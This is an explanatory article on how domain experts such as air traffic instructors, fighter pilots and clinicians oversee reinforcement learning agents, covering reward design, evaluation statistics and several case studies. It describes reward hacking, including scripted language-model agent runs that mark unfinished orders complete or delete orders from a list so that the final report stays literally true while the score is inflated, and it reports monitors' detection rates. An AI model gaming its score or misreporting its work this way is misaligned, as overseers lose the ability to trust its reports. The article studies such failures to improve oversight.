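# Domain experts without machine-learning training as overseers of reinforcement learning agents

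## What reinforcement learning optimises and what a domain expert can judge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Such agents include GT Sophy, which races cars in a video game, and AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. To judge these agents, organisations often ask people who do the same work, such as pilots, doctors and air traffic controllers. Most of these people have never trained a machine-learning model.

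A domain expert is a person skilled in the task an agent performs who has no training in machine learning. Much of the research on how people judge agents uses lay participants, who have neither the skill nor the training, and some uses developers, who build such systems. Results from one group may not hold for another. A lay participant has no professional norms to compare the agent's behaviour with, and a developer may recognise a badly written score that a surgeon would not understand.

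### States, actions and returns

At each step, an agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward. A formula called the reward function produces this number. In the hospital setting of *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), the state holds the patient's demographics, vital signs and earlier treatment, and the action is a treatment decision. The policy is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A trajectory, or trace, is the recorded or simulated sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. For a patient, it represents the course of the hospital stay.

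Training aims at the total over a whole trajectory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write this total, the discounted return, as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here τ is the trajectory, s_t the state at step t, a_t the action, r the reward function and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 35 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 90 if γ is 0.99. A low discount factor favours quick gains, but a doctor or pilot who watches the finished agent cannot directly see which value its developers chose.

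During training, the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to a higher return become more likely. The designer can convey an intention only through the reward function and the environment in which the agent practises, and even specialists find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they intend. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who were developers rather than domain experts, to train an agent in a simple grid game. The agent has to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the practitioners wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly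 from what they intended.

The researchers attributed the trouble partly to practitioners scoring each situation by how good it seemed on its own, while the algorithm adds the scores up. Someone might reason that being hungry but not thirsty is a decent position, because the next step is to eat, and give it the same reward as being fed. The best policy is then to walk to the water and drink until the game ends.

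### Reward hacking and its look-alikes

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy, the reward function used in training, leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what people want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets that condition. Across all possible policies, including those that choose partly at random, it holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward.

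That result concerns what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not establish whether the policy produced by training does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a threshold for this, a baseline policy such as typical human behaviour. A policy hacks its reward if it optimises the proxy but gets less true reward than the baseline. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, autonomous vehicles learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still, so the average rose even though the true reward fell below that of ordinary human driving. The baseline suits domain experts because current practice is what they know best.

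But an overseer sees behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose an airport trains an agent to put arriving flights in order for a single runway. The designers want less delay. Their reward function deducts one point for each minute a flight waits within 40 miles of the airport, because their recordings covered only that area. On a typical morning, human controllers produce 30 minutes of delay, all within that area, and score −30. A controller watches the agent send a small aircraft on a long loop to the north.

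The loop may be reward hacking, since it lies 45 miles out, where waiting is not penalised. It may be a failure of skill, in which the agent has not learned to merge two streams of traffic in a changing wind, leaves too small a gap and has to send the aircraft round. It may be a perception error, in which the data feed still reports an aircraft that landed five minutes ago and the loop would be sensible if that aircraft were there. Or the agent may have found a good strategy that is unfamiliar to the controllers at this airport, who have always landed flights in order of arrival. Small aircraft need extra distance behind heavy ones, so the agent holds this one back and lands three heavy aircraft in a row, which shortens the queue for everybody.

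| Cause of the loop | Score for the morning | Actual delay | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −5 | 50 minutes | Waiting time beyond 40 miles |
| Honest failure | −50 | 50 minutes | A replay with correct data, in which the error recurs |
| Defect of perception | −45 | 45 minutes | The agent's inputs beside the real traffic picture |
| Good but unfamiliar strategy | −20 | 20 minutes | Delay and safety margins across all flights |

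Each case needs a different remedy. Designers have to rewrite the reward function after a hack, train the agent further after an ordinary failure, and repair the data feed after a perception error. If the strategy is good, they should leave it alone, and a controller who stops the loop makes that morning's results worse.

In this example, a high score alongside a long delay reveals the hack. Real cases can be harder to judge, because an honest failure may also leave the score well above the real result. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which a language-model agent matches orders with delivery records. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete. Three scripted runs all reached the full score of 1.0 with only half of the six orders right. The first worked through every order but entered two wrong quantities and left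 out a piece of evidence. The second handled three orders and marked all six complete. The third handled three and removed the other three from the list. Kezendirane told the runs apart by undoing the suspected manipulation and recomputing the score, which stayed at 1.0 for the honest run and fell to 0.5 for the manipulated ones. A person who read only the agent's final report would have had little basis for telling them apart, since the report from the run with the shortened list was literally true.

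Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a semi-formal definition in which the agent's trajectories look like the steady pursuit of some goal but earn a low true reward. This can happen even when the reward function is sound, if the agent learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. An observer can find this very hard to distinguish from reward hacking.

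### What the expert knows and what stays hidden

The controller who watches the loop has knowledge that the developers probably lack. This includes written norms, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, and unwritten knowledge, such as how many late route changes a crew can absorb or when a sequence that breaks no rule is still careless. A controller also knows what happens after the scoring stops, for instance that a flight held too long may have to divert to another airport. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight accordingly. Domain experts evaluate outputs using their knowledge of the field and its context, and developers monitor technical functions against benchmarks.

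The controller cannot see most of the causes of the behaviour. The radar screen does not mark the distance at which the deductions stop, so the controller has no reason to care whether the loop lies 35 or 45 miles out. The controller also cannot see the simulator. If its aircraft never ran short of fuel, nothing in training discouraged long waits, and watching more traffic would not reveal this.

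Training data can mislead in a subtler way, which Ji and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary hospital. Doctors there treat sick patients aggressively and healthy ones hardly at all, and sick patients die more often even with treatment. If the developers leave severity of illness out of the state, the data link treatment with death, and never treating anyone may wrongly appear to be the best policy. Researchers working on sepsis have found something similar, where a policy of giving no drugs at all received a high estimated value relative to current practice. Doctors know that sicker patients get more treatment, and any doctor would reject such a policy, but few could trace it to a missing variable without first learning what the developers left out.

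Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Their examples of useful cues include violations of domain-specific rules, which an expert can spot unaided, and signs of a mismatch between training and deployment, which an expert can recognise only if told something about the training. A domain expert can therefore often tell that a behaviour is unacceptable, but can much less often tell why it arose.

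Even an expert's judgement of whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable becomes less reliable when the agent departs from normal practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed evidence on human oversight generally. It also notes the more basic objection that people build many of these systems to make better decisions than experts do. An overseer who treats every departure from normal practice as an error will block improvements as well as mistakes.

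*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the grades a language model had given to 82 test answers. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the participants' main requests was to know what the system could do and how it reached its decisions. The finding applies only loosely to a pilot or a nurse, because the system was not an agent acting over many steps and the computer scientists may well have known some machine learning.

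### Why the task falls to domain experts

Faas and colleagues write that the overseer is typically either a domain expert or someone specially trained to detect AI failures, because monitoring and intervention require expert judgement. They adopt a four-part test that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which they can lose through fatigue) and the motivation to do the job properly. Professional skill provides some of the necessary knowledge, while power and motivation depend largely on the employer.

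The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, sets similar requirements for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires such a system to enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The article does not define competence or mention machine learning, so a hospital could plausibly argue that an experienced physician who has taken the supplier's course meets the standard.

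Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy, so that employers need only take measures to support it among their staff.

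When regulators write the separate aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take into account the section of the Act that contains Article 14, but the Omnibus does not name the section that contains Article 26, which requires competent overseers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), has nonetheless told aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to include training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning.

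### Measuring an overseer

To compare overseers, researchers need a score that rises when an overseer catches a bad case and falls when they object to a good one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes its score from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions in which a person must pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a bad case, such as a harmful recommendation or a flawed agent (one that researchers have given a known defect).

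The hit rate, H, is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of good cases that the overseer flags. Either rate alone means little, since a person who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Both also depend on what the researchers count as bad. If the airport's controller flags a harmful failure that isn't reward hacking, that is a hit when the task is to find harmful behaviour, but a false alarm when the task is to find reward hacking.

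Sensitivity combines the two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The evidence from good cases and the evidence from bad cases can be pictured as two overlapping bell curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains sensitivity as the distance between their peaks. When sensitivity is zero, the overseer cannot tell bad cases from good ones. Because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, which are common when a test contains few bad cases, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half a case to each count, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) / (bad cases + 1).

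Response bias is the overseer's general readiness to flag, whatever the ability to discriminate. The usual measure is the criterion

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Bias is negative for someone who flags readily and positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for keeping bias separate from sensitivity, using the example of two forensic analysts who both trust their AI tools but make different kinds of error. Bias can change greatly with instructions, at least in Kezendirane's monitors, which were language models rather than people. With one set of instructions, a small model caught 13 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score and wrongly flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, the same model caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the honest failures.

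The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the base rate and the harm from each of the two kinds of error determine how readily an overseer should flag a case. The rarer bad cases are and the more harmful a false alarm is, the more evidence the overseer should require. The base rate also affects what share of alarms are correct. Kezendirane notes that honest failures are far more common than hacking, so a monitor that treats every inflated score as hacking sends its reviewers a large number of false alarms. For the same reason, an experiment in which half the agents have defects can measure an overseer's sensitivity, but it doesn't show what share of that person's alarms would be correct on a hospital ward where defects are rare.

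## Controllers and pilots assessing an agent by watching it

The airport controller who watched an agent send a small aircraft on a long loop had only a radar picture and professional experience to judge it by. Air traffic control instructors assess human trainees in much the same way. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked working instructors at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, to assess two computer agents as they would trainees. Neither agent used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows hand-written rules, and Falcon uses an optimiser to search for good routes. The study is still relevant to reinforcement learning because the instructors judged only what the agents did with the traffic, and they could judge a learned policy in the same way.

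### A trainee course for machines

NATS teaches new controllers the fundamentals in a five-month course called Area Basic. Trainees take lessons on subjects such as weather and aircraft performance, and work through about 30 simulator exercises set in Medway, a fictional block of airspace. They then take an exam on exercises they have not seen. Researchers from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute spent a year in workshops with controllers and instructors, adapting the course into Machine Basic Training, a version for computer agents. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

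The human course grades six competencies, and the machine version keeps four of them. Safety means keeping aircraft apart, and controlling means steering them and changing their height effectively. Planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop, and coordination means handing each aircraft to the neighbouring sector at the agreed height. The researchers left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. They also left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio.

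In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor considers the written reasons for every grade below "fully achieved" and will usually forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated one. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

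The exercises contain hand-placed conflicts between aircraft, so a simulator that flew the aircraft slightly differently could remove a conflict or create a new one. To check this, the researchers fed instructions recorded from real trainees into their own simulator and compared the resulting flight paths. In each of the three exam exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within the tolerances instructors had suggested, 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet in height. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

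### How far the instructors agreed

One instructor's assessment is of little use if another instructor would have given a different one. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. They then measured how similarly the instructors ranked the scenarios. Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated, had a mean of 0.59. Kendall's W, which compares all the instructors at once on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

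The second figure adds little to the first. If m instructors all score every scenario, the mean rho follows directly from W:

$$\bar{\rho}=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58. The formula also shows that if instructors scored at random, W would be about 1/m, or 0.14 for seven instructors, rather than zero. The researchers shuffled the scores many times to compare their results with chance, and the real figures were clearly higher.

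Carvell and colleagues call this correlation (rho = 0.59) strong agreement. The instructors broadly agreed on which performances were better, but two of them could still easily differ over a particular run, which is a good reason to have an assessor who reads several reports. They also scored agents about as consistently as they scored trainees. This is encouraging because an agent's unfamiliar style could have made it harder to grade.

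Agreement does not establish that the instructors were right, because they all teach at the same college and may well share blind spots. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to include flawed agents and count how many the instructors caught.

### Separated aircraft and unsatisfactory safety

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk's developers then revised its rules, and it took the exam again in August.

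| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades seem inconsistent with the traffic records. Aircraft on the course must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and Falcon never broke this rule. Its assessor wrote that there were "no losses of separation in any of the exercises" but that Falcon had not ensured safety in several situations. Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

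Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing paths will meet in six minutes. An agent waits three minutes, then turns one of them, and they pass eight miles apart. An instructor would still mark the agent down if it could have acted at once, for example by sending one aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the other. For those three minutes, the safety of both aircraft depended on a later instruction, which a slow reply from a pilot or a change in the wind could have made ineffective.

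A reward function that deducted points only for losses of separation would not have penalized Falcon. The trajectory records only what happened, but the instructors also graded what would have happened if the agent had stopped giving instructions. Developers could build this standard into a reward function, for instance by projecting every aircraft forward at each step as if no more instructions were coming, but they would first have to learn from a controller that the standard exists. It is also strict, since a single perceived safety error often lowers a grade severely, for trainees as well as machines.

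The written reports helped Hawk's developers more than the grades could have. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, one by enough to affect two other sectors, and that Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk gave more priority to exit heights, spotted conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft left at the right height. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the exam, because the study describes only one set of three exam exercises and the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's first attempt.

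A reinforcement learning agent would be harder to correct in this way. Hawk's developers could turn a comment about late planning into a new rule, but a learned policy usually contains no rule to edit. Its developers would have to change the reward function or the simulator and train again, which could make something else worse. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions and have experts judge the resulting behaviour. They also observe that Hawk earned higher marks than Falcon for controlling partly because its rules came from interviews with controllers, which made its technique look familiar, and that a learned policy might get lower marks for looking unfamiliar.

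### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Fighter pilots have assessed agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the US military research agency DARPA, eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s. The final was in August 2020. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the winner, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 instructor pilot by five fights to nil. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against 102 other agents.

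The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

$$D(d)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{3000-d}{2500} & 500\le d\le 3000\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

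An aircraft 2,000 feet from its target did damage at a rate of 0.4, and one at 500 feet at a rate of 1. The formula therefore favoured getting close. It did not deduct anything for getting too close or take account of the direction of the attack. Falco flew hard at its opponent from the start and fired as the two aircraft approached head-on. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by the team that ran the competition for DARPA, attributes Falco's success to these aggressive and very accurate frontal attacks.

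American training rules forbid such attacks. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and they may not shoot from an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 0 is directly behind the target and 180 is head-on. The simulation left out both limits. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said that the agent and the human pilot both routinely broke them.

A fighter pilot can recognise these breaches immediately, but whether they are faults depends on what the agent is for. Real combat has no such limits, and an agent that wins by ignoring them may have found a good strategy. On a training flight with people aboard both aircraft, the same behaviour would be dangerous, and a score that encouraged it would be a poor proxy for what the air force wanted. Banger argued that training rules build habits into pilots, and that an opponent without those habits can exploit them, but also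 said that in a real fight, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning a shot from ahead.

DARPA wanted pilots to trust such agents, and Javorsek said he would call the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that Falco looked intelligent and creative. Banger said it would show a lack of integrity to leave and claim not to trust the agent's fine control and its ability to score kills. This endorsement was limited, and the conditions favored the agent. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn.

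Unlike a spectator, Banger could also change the test. The rules did not allow agents to learn during the event, but the pilot could adapt. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft automatically loses. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit almost half the time when they were defending. Falco did not break it, and won again. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, thought Banger had been trying to exploit the old weakness. A pilot who knows where earlier versions failed can deliberately test for the same failure, which is more efficient than waiting for it to appear.

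Experts' observations helped shape the training of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent, which also beat the human pilot 5–0. The agent chose between three separately trained policies. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched "a few playbacks" of each policy's behaviour, and the developers adjusted the reward functions until they were satisfied, much as GT Sophy's developers did with test drivers. One policy's reward function favoured a position behind the opponent and penalised coming too close. The other two reward functions had neither term, and those policies learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. A viewer could see the head-on attacks but would have to read the reward functions to connect them to the missing terms.

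Pope and colleagues describe these evaluations as qualitative, so there is no count of the faults the experts caught or missed. DeMay and colleagues, who trained their own agents, give some reason for caution about the method, warning that rewards built from expert knowledge often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game.

### Safety pilots aboard the X-62A

From December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force had agents fly the X-62A, an F-16 modified for software control. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights, but some differences from the simulated results. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent fought a human pilot in another F-16. Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. As test pilots, they were better prepared than most pilots to judge unfamiliar behaviour.

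According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real F-16, so the developers added structural limits before the live dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team also wrote safety algorithms for the agent, sometimes revising the flight software within a day. It cites a DARPA video in which the agency says that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

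The safety pilots could disconnect the agent at any moment, but Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says they never had to during the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed the DARPA programme, told Aerospace America that the ride "wasn't terribly different" from flying with human students, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either. The comparison is reasonable for trust in the air, but after landing an instructor can ask the student to explain a manoeuvre. In a 2022 briefing, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek had said that agents trained entirely by deep reinforcement learning offered "very little explainability".

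The lack of interventions could mean that the agents flew safely, or that they occasionally flew badly and the pilots were slow to react or unwilling to spoil a test. The published accounts identify no cases of bad flying, so we can't calculate what share of them the pilots caught. The military has not released the results of the dogfights either, although Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots.

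Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) measured the pilots themselves in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. In live flight, nine pilots went through nine scenarios in which they managed a wider mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how they divided their gaze between the agent's flying and the other task, and how hard they were working. These measures may indicate how much a pilot trusts an agent, but the researchers could not yet tell whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low, because that also depends on how well the agent was flying. A briefing published by the US National Defense Industrial Association suggests comparing the pilot's trust with an independent assessment based on how the agent has performed in similar situations.

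*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment with a system meant to improve how pilots divide their attention. During live manoeuvres, pilots carried out other combat tasks while an agent appeared to be flying, though its control was only simulated. With the system guiding their attention, the pilots did better at their tasks, felt more trust and had a lower mental workload. The researchers did not set out to measure how many faults the pilots caught. The experiment raised trust by changing the cockpit, and greater trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

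### Causes and rare situations

Hawk and Falcon illustrate how little observers can learn about the cause of an agent's behaviour by watching it. Assessors made almost the same complaint about both, that the agent kept aircraft apart without ensuring that they would stay apart. But Hawk was following rules taken from interviews with controllers, while Falcon was searching for efficient routes. Hawk may therefore need a further rule, while Falcon may need an optimiser that allows for late replies and uncertain winds. If a learned policy had shown the same fault, an instructor would have written the same comment, but the cause might have been a simulator in which pilots always responded at once.

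Rare situations are a problem of numbers. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous on a proportion p of flights, independently each time. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in n flights is

$$P(\text{no incident})=(1-p)^n$$

If an agent has a serious fault on 13% of flights, it still has about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without one. So even if all 21 flights of the X-62A went perfectly, they could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a serious fault on one flight in eight. They are weaker evidence than that, because the team changed the software overnight and swapped between agents from several suppliers, so no single policy flew all 21. The three half-hour exercises in the air traffic study have the same limitation.

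Javorsek said driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles to prove they are at least as trustworthy as human drivers. The Air Force had one suitable aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposed converting whole squadrons for testing and counting the hours flown between disengagements. That would supply more data, but disengagements also depend on the pilot. A nervous pilot who switches the agent off at every surprise makes it look worse than a relaxed pilot does, even if the agent flies the same way.

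More flights help only if they include the conditions in which the agent might fail. Search (2025), a military test pilot, points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents in the X-62A dogfights received their opponent's position and movements directly as data, rather than having to work them out from a radar that gives false readings or a camera that loses its target against the sky. The safety pilots therefore could not see how the agents would cope with such errors.

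Testing has since moved in that direction. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used infrared sensor data to carry out 27 interceptions over eight flights. DARPA has also begun flying an agent in an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, again with a person supervising (DARPA, 2026). These flights expose the agents to more of what they would meet in service, though 27 interceptions are still few for finding a rare fault.

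Experts can need fewer hours if they choose what to watch. The NATS exercises pack difficult conflicts into 30 minutes, and Banger went straight for the minimum altitude. This works for difficulties the expert can anticipate. But NATS designed its exercises to test people, and a learned policy may fail in a situation that no trainee would find hard and nobody has thought to put in an exam.

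## Clinicians inspecting simulated patient trajectories

NATS could let Hawk and Falcon control simulated aircraft because engineers understand well how aircraft fly. No comparable simulator exists for a critically ill patient, and a hospital cannot let an untested agent choose drug doses for real patients. Developers therefore train treatment agents on the records of past patients. Clinicians can then compare the agent's recommendations with what doctors did, and examine the recoveries and deaths that a computer model predicts would have followed from those recommendations.

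### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these agents is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, concentrated on intravenous fluids, which restore the volume of circulating blood, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can damage them. Doctors vary widely in the doses they give.

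The developers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each stay and divided it into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. The developers split the dose of each treatment into five levels (none, and four increasing ranges), which gives 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of a trajectory and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

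The agent never treated anyone, even during training. The developers counted what had happened to earlier patients and estimated the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a moves next to state s′ as

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

where N is the number of times each combination occurs in the records. These probabilities make up a simple simulator of patients. An algorithm then worked out which treatment in each state led to the highest expected return, with a discount factor of 0.99. Because a handful of cases is poor evidence, the developers left out treatments that clinicians had chosen fewer than five times in a state.

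### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the return of one policy from trajectories that another policy produced. Here the trajectories come from doctors, and the question is how patients would have fared under the agent. A common method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. The weight of patient i is

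$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_e is the agent's probability of choosing the treatment the patient actually received at step t, and π_b is the doctors' probability of choosing it. The weighted version, which Komorowski and colleagues used, averages the patients' returns R_i:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the agent always recommends a single treatment in each state, a single disagreement by the doctor reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the agent at 70% of steps, independently each time, only about 1% of patients will match over all 13 steps. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis agent and found that an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those patients also had unusually short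 stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that the agent would follow its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that no patient's weight fell to zero. But if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, a single disagreement still makes a patient count about 1/2,400 as much, other things being equal.

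The method can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are very ill and receive drugs, and 20 of them die. The other 40 are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and two of them die. In total, 78 patients survive and 22 die, so the doctors' policy scores 56 (ignoring the discount factor). To evaluate a "zero-drug" policy, the method discards everyone who received drugs. That leaves 38 survivors and two deaths, which gives a score of 90.

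Komorowski and colleagues had included a zero-drug policy for comparison, and it scored higher than the doctors in most of their 500 trial models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their reply establishes that the agent had not simply learned to withhold treatment. They also conceded that a policy can score highly because of which patients the evaluation method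 keeps. This could happen to other policies in less obvious ways.

The 2018 study also reported, as evidence for its agent, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the dose the agent recommended. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own agent, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and all three graphs looked alike. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the doses from any policy that mostly recommends small ones will seem to match the doctors' doses in the cases that went well.

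A clinician can make better use of these scores after converting them into deaths. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate formula for a policy's value when a proportion m of patients die after T steps:

$$V\approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the doctors' policy scored 56.9 and the agent's scored 84.5. For stays of 13 steps, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in hospital, and the agent's to about 2%. The agent's figure would be about 8% if the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate had very short stays. In either case, adjusting two familiar treatments would have to prevent more than half of the deaths. An intensive care doctor has good reason to doubt an effect that large, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

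Newer evaluation methods have not removed the problem. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Rhee, a researcher at the company JLK, used a Korean registry of 129,033 patients to train agents to choose drugs after a stroke. One agent appeared to outperform the physicians (p = 0.0002). But the reward depended partly on disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill the patient was to begin with. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from the patients' initial condition, the apparent improvement shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

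### From one patient to a test

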